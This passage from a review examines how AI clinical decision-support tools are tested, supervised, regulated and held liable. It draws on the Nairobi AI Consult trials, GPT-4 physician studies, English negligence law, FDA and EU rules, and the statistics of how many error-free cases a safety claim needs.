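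Counting also hides differences in importance. A conflict that a smaller dose would solve counts as much as one that could cause a fatal bleed. A plan can address a goal without achieving it, and one medicine that needs weekly blood tests may be more of a burden than three ordinary tablets.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend that researchers have experts read the plans closely as well as measure their quality. They also propose new measures for chronic multimorbidity and discuss which public datasets are suitable. They warn that results can look promising despite safety problems that appear only on careful reading. Mor Peleg, one of GoCom's developers, is a co-author. The advice still needs testing because it is based on a review of existing methods and the team's own experience, but the example of the patient whose anticoagulant disappears supports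 it.

### Changing one fact

Another kind of test doesn't require experts to agree on a complete treatment plan. Researchers give a model the same case twice with one fact changed, and check whether the advice changes as it should. For example, a man with type 2 diabetes takes metformin, and his eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is 50 in one version and 25 in the other. The model should usually let him continue metformin in the first version and tell him to stop in the second. Experts can agree on this even if they disagree about the rest of his treatment.

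Each version of a case needs several runs. Suppose a model ignores kidney function and advises stopping metformin in a random 60% of runs. With one run per version, it would continue the drug at an eGFR of 50 and stop it at 25 in 24% of pairs (0.4 × 0.6), and so appear to take kidney function into account. Over many runs, it would advise stopping about equally often in both versions, which would show that kidney function doesn't affect its advice.

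Even when experts disagree on a limit, evaluators can test a model by changing one value and keeping the rest of the case the same. A model could reasonably stop metformin at an eGFR of 45 or 30, the two limits in the earlier guideline example. But if it stopped the drug at 40 and restarted it at 35, it would be wrong under any guideline.

The opposite test changes details of a case that don't affect the right advice. Specialists chose ten such changes for each NOHARM case, for example an extra past illness. Every model did worse on the changed versions, although the clinical tools' scores fell less than the general models'. A model needs to pass both kinds of test, because a model that always gave the same advice would pass this kind, and a model that reacted to every detail could pass the other.

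Both are harder to write for patients with several conditions. An extra illness that wouldn't affect the treatment of an otherwise healthy person might change the plan for the 78-year-old. A fall in her kidney function could affect her anticoagulant dose, her painkillers and her heart drugs at once, so the researchers would have to list every change they expected. It may also be unclear which way the plan should change. In one of Fournier and colleagues' examples, an older patient has a suspected clot in the lungs and slightly weak kidneys. The dye used in a CT scan could damage the kidneys further, but the scan could confirm or rule out the clot.

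Many of the clear cases could come from guideline rules, since a program can find each numerical limit and write two patient cases, one on each side of it. Passing such tests would show that a model responds to the right facts by adjusting its decision in the right direction. The model could still start from a bad plan, such as reducing the dose of a drug the patient should never have been given.

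## Results when AI advice is used in patient care

In most clinics that use AI, a clinician sees the advice and can reject it before it affects the patient. This supervision catches only some errors. Clinicians who worked with AI wrote better diagnoses and plans, but the largest trial did not show that their patients did better. Very few of the patients resembled the 78-year-old.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

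Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each time the clinician finishes part of the record. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

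*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits, though the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. Penda had in effect assigned the clinicians at random. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of visits. In the main seven weeks, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

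The same results imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. About half the visits still had a treatment error after both the clinician and the model had checked the plan. Many of these errors are debatable, because two doctors rating the same visit agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.22 for treatment errors).

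About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and 61% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Patients' own reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

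### The randomised trial

A later trial at Penda measured whether patients recovered. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death.

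Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), though this result is also compatible with no effect.

The raw and adjusted results can show opposite effects because the groups attended the clinics in different proportions. One clinic treated 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group. Suppose treatment without AI fails in 4% of patients at one clinic and 1% at another, and AI cuts both rates by a quarter. If 60% of the AI group but 30% of the control group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rate is higher with AI (2.1%) than without it (1.9%).

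The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), trial co-author Bilal Mateen says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

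A panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged that clinicians with AI more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan, with the odds of each about 1.7 times as high as in the control group. But the specific decisions tracked in the trial did not clearly improve. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients in the AI group and 79% in the control group. Among adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% in the AI group started treatment, compared with 24% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement the panel saw may have been in the notes rather than the care.

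### How clinicians used the advice

Clinicians often didn't fully follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

In the first weeks of Korom and colleagues' study, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda then coached them and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of their visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, so a clinic that installed the same software without the coaching might see little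 benefit.

Clinicians also accepted bad advice. Trusting a machine's output too readily is called automation bias. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 Penda records from 2024, when the clinics used an earlier version of the tool. The model made a harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. However, a risk in the clinician's first notes was fully removed in 118 cases.

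These figures suggest automation bias but don't prove it, because some clinicians may have planned the same harmful treatment before they saw the advice. Safety estimates also depend heavily on the reviewers. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the early use of that version found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, as in the later review, the chance of finding none in 100 would be less than one in 3,000, so the two teams probably used different standards.

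Checking advice also takes time. In Korom's study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. At that pace, a clinician would see about one fewer patient an hour. In the later trial, visit length barely differed, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

### Doctors with GPT-4 on written cases

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to make management decisions on five written cases, using either ordinary references alone or those references plus GPT-4, a model from 2023. The cases came from real patients, and the physicians received the information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for the others, and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

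GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so there is no sign that adding a physician improved the score. However, the model's score comes from only 25 answers, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. The scoring also didn't penalise wrong answers, which favours long answers that mention many possibilities. Adjusting for answer length reduced the advantage of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. Graders judged that about as many answers could cause severe harm with GPT-4 (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

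One case in the trial's supplement resembles the 78-year-old's. A 72-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and acid reflux develops atrial fibrillation after emergency gallbladder surgery, and the physician must decide whether to start an anticoagulant. The answer key gives two points for recommending the drug and two for considering the patient's preferences or tolerance for risk.

GPT-4's printed answer did neither. It included a request for more information about her risk factors, although her age, diabetes and high blood pressure were all in the case. It also mentioned stage II kidney disease, which was not in the case. The answer lost no points for this invented detail under the scoring rules. A physician who knew the patient would probably notice it, but a tired one reading an otherwise sensible answer might not.

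An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, tested diagnosis instead. Fifty physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test these explanations. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, warns that the two trials' results could differ because of the tasks, the information available or the scoring. It is therefore too early to conclude that AI helps doctors more with management than with diagnosis.

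### Why omissions are harder to notice

Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which can be harder for a doctor to catch than a bad recommendation. If a model recommends ibuprofen for the 78-year-old, her doctor can see it and object. But if the model recommends oxygen, furosemide and close monitoring and leaves out an antibiotic for a possible infection, every item listed may look reasonable. To notice the missing antibiotic, the doctor has to think through the case independently, which is the work the tool was supposed to reduce.

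Suppose a doctor working alone misses a second condition in 20% of patients, a model misses it in 30%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the doctor always does a full assessment before considering the model's suggestions, the two together miss it in only 6% of patients. But if the doctor skips the full assessment in half the cases and only checks the model's list, they miss it in 18% (0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 30%). Most of the benefit of using the model is then lost, even though the doctor has reviewed all its answers.

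The results from Nairobi show that a reassuring signal can be wrong. In Korom's study, the doctors who rated the notes found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the model's final assessment of the treatment was green. This figure includes visits in which the clinician couldn't see the signal. Penda's safety reports include three cases in which clinicians had the tool but it did not suggest a safer alternative. In one, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have taken.

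AI can also catch omissions by clinicians. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but the tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Doctors can keep both checks independent by deciding before they see the advice. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this approach with 17 real cancer patients in Germany. A team of specialists agreed on a plan for each patient, then read recommendations from two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b. The team changed one plan because a model's recommendation included an abnormal scan finding that nobody had followed up. Team members considered the advice potentially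 hazardous in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other, but they had already made their decisions. Deciding first protects against automation bias but adds to the doctors' workload.

### When the AI talks to the patient

Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician is a research system that can talk to patients by video under a doctor's supervision. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, doctors compared written answers to 98 primary care questions without knowing which system wrote each one. They preferred the co-clinician's answer in 63 cases and GPT-5.4's in 30. The co-clinician made a critical error in one case.

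The system did less well in 120 simulated video consultations, in which ten doctors played patients based on 20 invented cases. It corrected one patient's inhaler technique and guided others through a shoulder examination. It matched or beat primary care doctors on 68 of about 140 aspects of the consultation, but the primary care doctors were better overall. Their lead was largest in spotting warning signs and guiding physical examinations, both of which would be essential for the 78-year-old. Having doctors play the patients also makes the test easier in one respect, because they know which symptoms they are supposed to report.

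Researchers have begun to test chatbots with real patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2026. One tested a chatbot for primary care, and the other tested a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist.

Members of the public may benefit little from using a capable model without a clinician's help. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual resources, such as a search engine, to identify the condition and decide what to do.

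| | Correct condition | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than those who used their usual resources. In the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, people often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

The score for identifying the condition fell the most, by at least 60 points. The score for choosing an action fell by at least 12 points, but the models alone had chosen correctly only slightly more than half the time. Better models might choose the right action more often, but they would still need to get the important facts from the user. All three models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for those facts.

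### Which patients the studies included

None of these studies reports a separate result for patients with several conditions, so they can't show whether supervision works for them.

| Study | Patients with several conditions |
|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Not excluded as a group, but the median age was about 21, and the study left out Penda's blood pressure programme |
| Agweyu and colleagues, randomised trial | Included, but only 1.5% of patients were over 55 |
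| Agweyu and colleagues, review of 2024 records | Not reported |
| Goh and colleagues, management trial | Included in at least one of the five cases |
| Buhr and colleagues | The models received each patient's other diagnoses |
| AI co-clinician | Not reported |
| UK public study | Not reported; the examples given are single conditions, such as anaemia |

The diagnoses in the randomised trial fell into an average of 2.4 categories per patient, but the categories overlap, so a single chest infection could probably count as both infectious and respiratory. The average therefore may not mean that multimorbidity was common. The trial also excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, so the 78-year-old could not have taken part on the night she became breathless.

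### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic can renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. As announced, the pilot covers common drugs that a patient already takes, but not painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injections. Doctors review the first renewals in each class of drug before the software handles that class alone. The software is supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

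Renewing a drug for a patient with several conditions is also a decision not to stop it or change the dose, so it may be less safe than it seems, even though the patient has already taken the drug. The 78-year-old's anticoagulant may have been right last year, but her kidney function could have fallen, or she could have started buying ibuprofen. A program that renewed the prescription without checking for such changes would make an error of omission, and no doctor would be there to notice. The pilot's results would be most informative if Utah reported how often the software refused a renewal or referred the patient, with separate figures for people with several conditions.

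## What would count as adequate clinical judgement

The trials of AI in patient care included very few people like the 78-year-old, so a hospital has to decide what standard a program must meet before it can be used in her care. The hospital could require that competent doctors agree with the program's decisions, that patients do at least as well as they do now, that the program reach its decisions in a sound way, or that someone answer for its mistakes. A program could meet just one of these standards.

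### Agreement with competent clinicians

For most combinations of conditions, no trial shows what to do. People who favour this standard argue that the judgement of competent doctors is then the best guide available, so a program is adequate if such doctors would defend its plans. The program doesn't have to match any particular doctor, because two good doctors may choose different plans for the 78-year-old's knees. A panel can also judge a plan the same day, without waiting to see whether she recovers.

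The main objection to judging a program by its agreement with doctors is that doctors can agree and still be wrong. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, until a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. A program that advised against those drugs in 1985 would have failed a test of agreement with those doctors.

Supporters can reply that disagreement should lead to a review instead of counting as a failure. The panel could read the program's reasons and decide whether its plan is defensible. This would help a program with good evidence for its plan, but in 1985 nobody had that evidence, and only a trial could provide it.

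### Outcomes at least as good as usual care

On this view, a program is adequate if patients do at least as well with it as without it, however it reaches its decisions, because they see a doctor to get better. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and the formulas in Meehl's comparison predicted well without reproducing a clinician's reasoning.

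Some people think AI already meets this standard. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an August 2026 *JAMA* article by the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that AI outperforms doctors at diagnosis, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping a human involved may make results worse. Two of the three have a commercial interest in the claim. The claim also goes well beyond the evidence from the trials in Nairobi, which tested AI advice to clinicians and found no clear effect on recovery.

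An average can hide harm to the patients who most need good judgement. Suppose a program treats 10,000 people, of whom 500 have several conditions:

| Patients | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with the program |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 with simpler problems | 190 | 152 |
| 500 with several conditions | 30 | 50 |
| All 10,000 | 220 | 202 |

The program would pass on total deaths even if it caused more deaths among patients like the 78-year-old. Researchers can address this by reporting results separately for such patients, but that requires even larger trials. To show that a program has not raised a 2% failure rate above 2.5%, they would need about 9,700 patients in each group. (This assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success if the program makes no difference.) That is twice as many patients as in the randomised trial in Nairobi, and the model would probably be obsolete by the time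 the results came out.

### A sound process

A third group would judge how the program made its decision, because a good decision can turn out badly. For the 78-year-old, they would ask whether it considered heart failure and infection together, took account of what she wants, gave reasons her doctor could check and identified what was still uncertain. This can reveal a fault long before outcomes do. By this standard, the NHS model's advice to stop verapamil immediately was a mistake even if following it would not have hurt the patient.

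A program's stated reasons may not be what produced its advice. A language model can write a convincing explanation for either of two opposite plans, so a good explanation does not prove that a decision is good. It is not necessary for a good decision either, since experienced doctors also struggle to explain how they reach their decisions.

When a model's explanation bases its advice on a particular fact, evaluators can change that fact and check whether the advice changes too, as it should. This is more reliable than reading the explanation, but it works only for reasons that someone thought to test.

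### Whether tests can capture judgement

On another view, these checks all miss what matters most. In *Thinking about Thinking*, Kathryn Montgomery (2009) argues that clinical judgement is what Aristotle called phronesis, or practical wisdom, which means knowing what to do in a particular situation when no rule gives the answer. She accepts that some answers are wrong, but thinks there is almost always a range of acceptable ones.

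Montgomery argues that doctors learn this skill from cases and from maxims that contradict each other. Occam's razor is the advice not to assume more diseases than necessary, while Hickam's dictum is that a patient can have any number of diseases. The 78-year-old's doctor could use Occam's razor to settle on heart failure alone, or Hickam's dictum to keep looking for pneumonia. No rule determines which maxim to follow, so the doctor has to judge from the details of the patient's case.

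Montgomery concludes that medicine will never be able to hand over diagnosis and the choice of treatment to programs, however helpful they are. Patients vary too much, and the exceptional cases that a program could handle "will not arrive marked as such."

One reply is that medicine already certifies practical wisdom in people through exams and years of supervised practice. A senior doctor can recognise good judgement in a trainee without being able to define it, and could do the same for a program. Montgomery also wrote when most medical programs followed written rules or simple formulas. A language model learns partly from descriptions of cases and can respond to details that nobody listed in advance, which is somewhat closer to how she thinks doctors learn.

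But an exam result is better evidence of a person's clinical ability than of a program's. Someone who can answer questions about sepsis will nearly always notice that a patient has turned grey, whereas a program can pass the exam without that ability. In the British study of the public, people using the models named the right condition far less often than the models did alone. Supervised practice should therefore count for more with programs than it does with doctors. Montgomery's "never" is too strong, but she makes a good point about unmarked cases, since language models are poor at recognising when a case is beyond them.

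### Someone to answer for the decision

If a doctor harms the 78-year-old patient, she can demand an explanation, complain to a regulator or sue. The doctor may have to pay compensation or stop practising. A program can't be held to account in these ways, so some people think its decisions are inadequate, however accurate, unless a person or organisation accepts responsibility for them.

Accepting responsibility doesn't make advice more accurate, and it can be a formality. A doctor who approves 200 AI decisions a day takes the blame for errors without a real chance to catch them. The best approach is to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the mistake. That might be the developer if the model used the wrong dose limit, the hospital if it supplied incomplete records, or the doctor if the error was obvious.

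### How the law judges doctors

The starting point in English law is that a professional is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper (Legal Futures, *The evolving standard*). This test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a patient fractured his hips during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctor gave him no muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about using one, and the hospital won.

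In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1998), the House of Lords added a requirement that expert opinion withstand logical analysis. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a breathing tube into a two-year-old boy, and the Lords accepted the opinion of the hospital's experts.

If some responsible doctors would give the 78-year-old furosemide tonight and others would wait, her doctor may do either, provided the choice is logical. But a doctor who recommends a treatment must also tell her about the risks and alternatives that would matter to her. The UK Supreme Court established this duty in 2015, and agreement among doctors does not override it.

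In the United States, the standard of care is broadly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would do in similar circumstances. The details vary by state, and courts usually rely on expert witnesses. In both countries, a patient who sues for negligence must also show that the mistake caused the harm. The law sets a minimum for individual decisions, which a doctor can meet without being especially good.

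### Who is liable when software advises

A doctor can face a claim for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice. According to Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*, when a doctor follows AI advice that turns out to be wrong, courts will have to consider whether relying on it was logical and supported by a responsible body of medical opinion. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* points out that this test is hard to apply when people can't understand the reasons for the advice.

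In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on harms caused by AI. It concluded that English law can already resolve most disputes. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, and for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee. The statement is not binding, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes, but courts may find it persuasive.

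According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), NHS trusts that use AI also have a duty of care that they can't delegate. If the 78-year-old's hospital used faulty software, it could not simply tell her to sue the supplier.

Doctors worry that they will still carry most of the risk. According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, argues that doctors should not automatically be held liable when someone else's tool contributes to harm. The society has an interest in this position, but the position is reasonable where the doctor had no practical way to detect the error.

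### Current American and European rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when advice software is not a device and so falls outside those rules. The software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
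- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The guidance excludes urgent decisions from the fourth criterion because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the advice. A program that told the emergency doctor what to give the 78-year-old tonight would therefore be a device, as would one that read her ultrasound scan. A program that warned her family doctor about combining ibuprofen with her anticoagulant could be exempt.

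Software usually has to offer options instead of a single directive to stay outside the FDA's device rules. But the FDA does not intend to enforce those rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as softer than the agency's 2022 position. One of the FDA's examples is a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that accounts for the patient's other conditions and preferences, for a professional to revise and finalise. It is unclear who decides that only one plan is appropriate, and patients with several conditions often have more than one appropriate plan.

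The exemption also assumes that doctors will catch mistakes if they have the time and information. The results from Nairobi give reason to doubt this. The FDA itself warns that people who rely on automated advice may fail to act because nothing prompted them to.

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment, with stricter requirements if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The EU's AI Act classes AI medical devices that need this assessment as high-risk, which means they must meet rules on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, although those rules did not yet apply in late 2026.

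The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI, which includes language models. Its August 2026 discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently a program acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages of testing. Developers would first test the program's knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm its performance under realistic conditions. One option for the second stage is shadow deployment, in which a program runs on real patients' data without influencing their care.

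The paper is not guidance and changes no rules, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes. By November, the agency had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### Licensing software like a trainee

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether AI should need a licence, as clinicians do. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, but most do one narrow job, whereas a language model can do many. Under the proposed licensing system (described in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*), a program would have to pass exams and work under supervision before receiving a licence for specified tasks and patients. A board could suspend the licence. The supervising clinician and institution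 would be liable for higher-risk tasks, and the developer would become liable as the program worked more independently.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. Penn LDI gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. An AI program would first have to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. Clinicians would then review its work on a set number of patients. It might next get a one- or two-year licence to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe.

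Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports a third proposal, from Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. They complain that device rules suit generative AI poorly. Google would benefit from workable rules for such products, but the complaint is common. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model state law drafted by the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, has separate licences for software that informs and software that acts.

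The main attraction of staged licences is that they combine all four standards. Their weakness is that passing exams and a period of supervision may be weak evidence of how well a system would treat unusual patients. If reviewers found no severe harm in 1,000 supervised cases, the true rate could still be three in 1,000, and far higher among patients with the 78-year-old's conditions.

### How much evidence is enough

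Suppose a program severely harms a share p of patients. The chance that it harms nobody in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n cases, evaluators can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. NOHARM has 100 cases, so a result with no errors would show only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without an error.

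That result would apply only to the average patient. If 1% of patients have a particular pair of conditions, 3,000 cases include about 30 of them, and 30 clean cases are compatible with a harm rate of nearly 10%. Testing each combination separately requires far more:

| Harm rate to show is below one in 1,000 | Combinations | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all patients | – | 3,000 |
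| Each pair among the 78-year-old's four conditions | 6 | 18,000 |
| Each pair among 40 conditions | 780 | 2.34 million |
| Each group of three among 40 conditions | 9,880 | 29.64 million |

A doctor who spent ten minutes on each case and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 195 years to check 2.34 million cases. A patient with four conditions counts towards six pairs of conditions, so careful selection could considerably reduce the number of cases, but rare pairs would still be hard to find.

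Even a program that harmed one patient in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without harming anyone. Allowing one harm would give such a program a better chance of passing, but the test would then need about 4,700 cases.

The formula works only if the cases are independent, so 100 rewordings of each of 30 cases don't count as 3,000 cases. This matters for the test of ChatGPT Health, where nearly all the missed emergencies came from one asthma scenario.

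A fault in a widely used program can affect patients in every clinic that uses it, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. This is a reason to test software this thoroughly even though nobody tests doctors this way. But a developer can also correct the program everywhere at once, if someone notices the fault.

### Narrow scope, targeted tests and monitoring

Since no one can test every combination, one solution is to restrict what a program may do. If a program only advised on osteoarthritis pain in people who also have heart failure, kidney disease or atrial fibrillation, testing it would involve three pairs of conditions, or 9,000 clean cases. The program would also have to recognise patients outside that scope, including those whose records leave out a condition.

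Developers can also concentrate on combinations in which treatments conflict dangerously. If experts picked 50 of the 780 pairs, testing them would take 150,000 cases. Developers could simulate that many patients, although good results might not carry over to real ones.

Frequent faults take much less testing to find. If a program ignores poor kidney function half the time, five test cases in which it matters have a 97% chance of exposing the fault. Targeted tests are therefore an efficient way to find common mistakes, but they can't rule out rare ones.

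Monitoring after release has to cover the rest. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. That trade-off makes sense for advice that a doctor can easily reverse, but it is harder to justify when the first sign of a problem could be a death.

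Monitoring also depends on people noticing and reporting harm. If clinics report one in ten severe harms, 3,000 cases without a report show only that the true rate of severe harm is below about one in 100. Developers may also have to repeat much of the testing after they update a model, because the old version's safety record may not apply to the new one. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA suggests periodic retesting, partly because patients and data also change.

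### Advice, supervised action and action alone

The more a program does without a doctor, the more it should have to prove. One way to apply the four standards is:

| Standard | Advice to a doctor | Action under supervision | Action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Doctors would defend its plans | Doctors also agree with its choice of cases to flag | Independent reviewers find almost no dangerous decisions in large samples |
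| Outcomes | Patients do no worse when doctors have the advice | No worse, counting cases nobody reviewed | A randomised trial shows no worse results, including for patients with several conditions |
| Process | The doctor can check its reasons and see what is missing | It flags problems in time for someone to step in | It reliably stops when a case is outside its scope |
| Responsibility | Mainly the doctor and hospital | Mainly the hospital, which must give supervisors enough time | Mainly the developer or operator, with insurance |

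Supervised action can offer less protection than its name suggests. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) distinguishes between a human who checks each output before anything happens and one who monitors a program that acts independently. It compares the second to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office.

Suppose a program treats 10,000 patients and makes 20 dangerous decisions. If it flags 10 of them for a supervisor, who corrects eight, 12 still reach patients. A more careful supervisor could stop at most two more, because the other 10 were never flagged, so evaluators should measure how many dangerous decisions the program fails to flag.

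Whether a program's judgement is adequate also depends on the task. A program might be good enough to suggest alternatives to ibuprofen to the 78-year-old's family doctor, who has time to check them and ask her what she wants. That same program might not be good enough to start furosemide on its own while her blood pressure is low. Utah's prescription renewals are between these two tasks in urgency, but the software is meant to act alone, so it should have to meet the requirements in the last column for the drugs and patients it covers.
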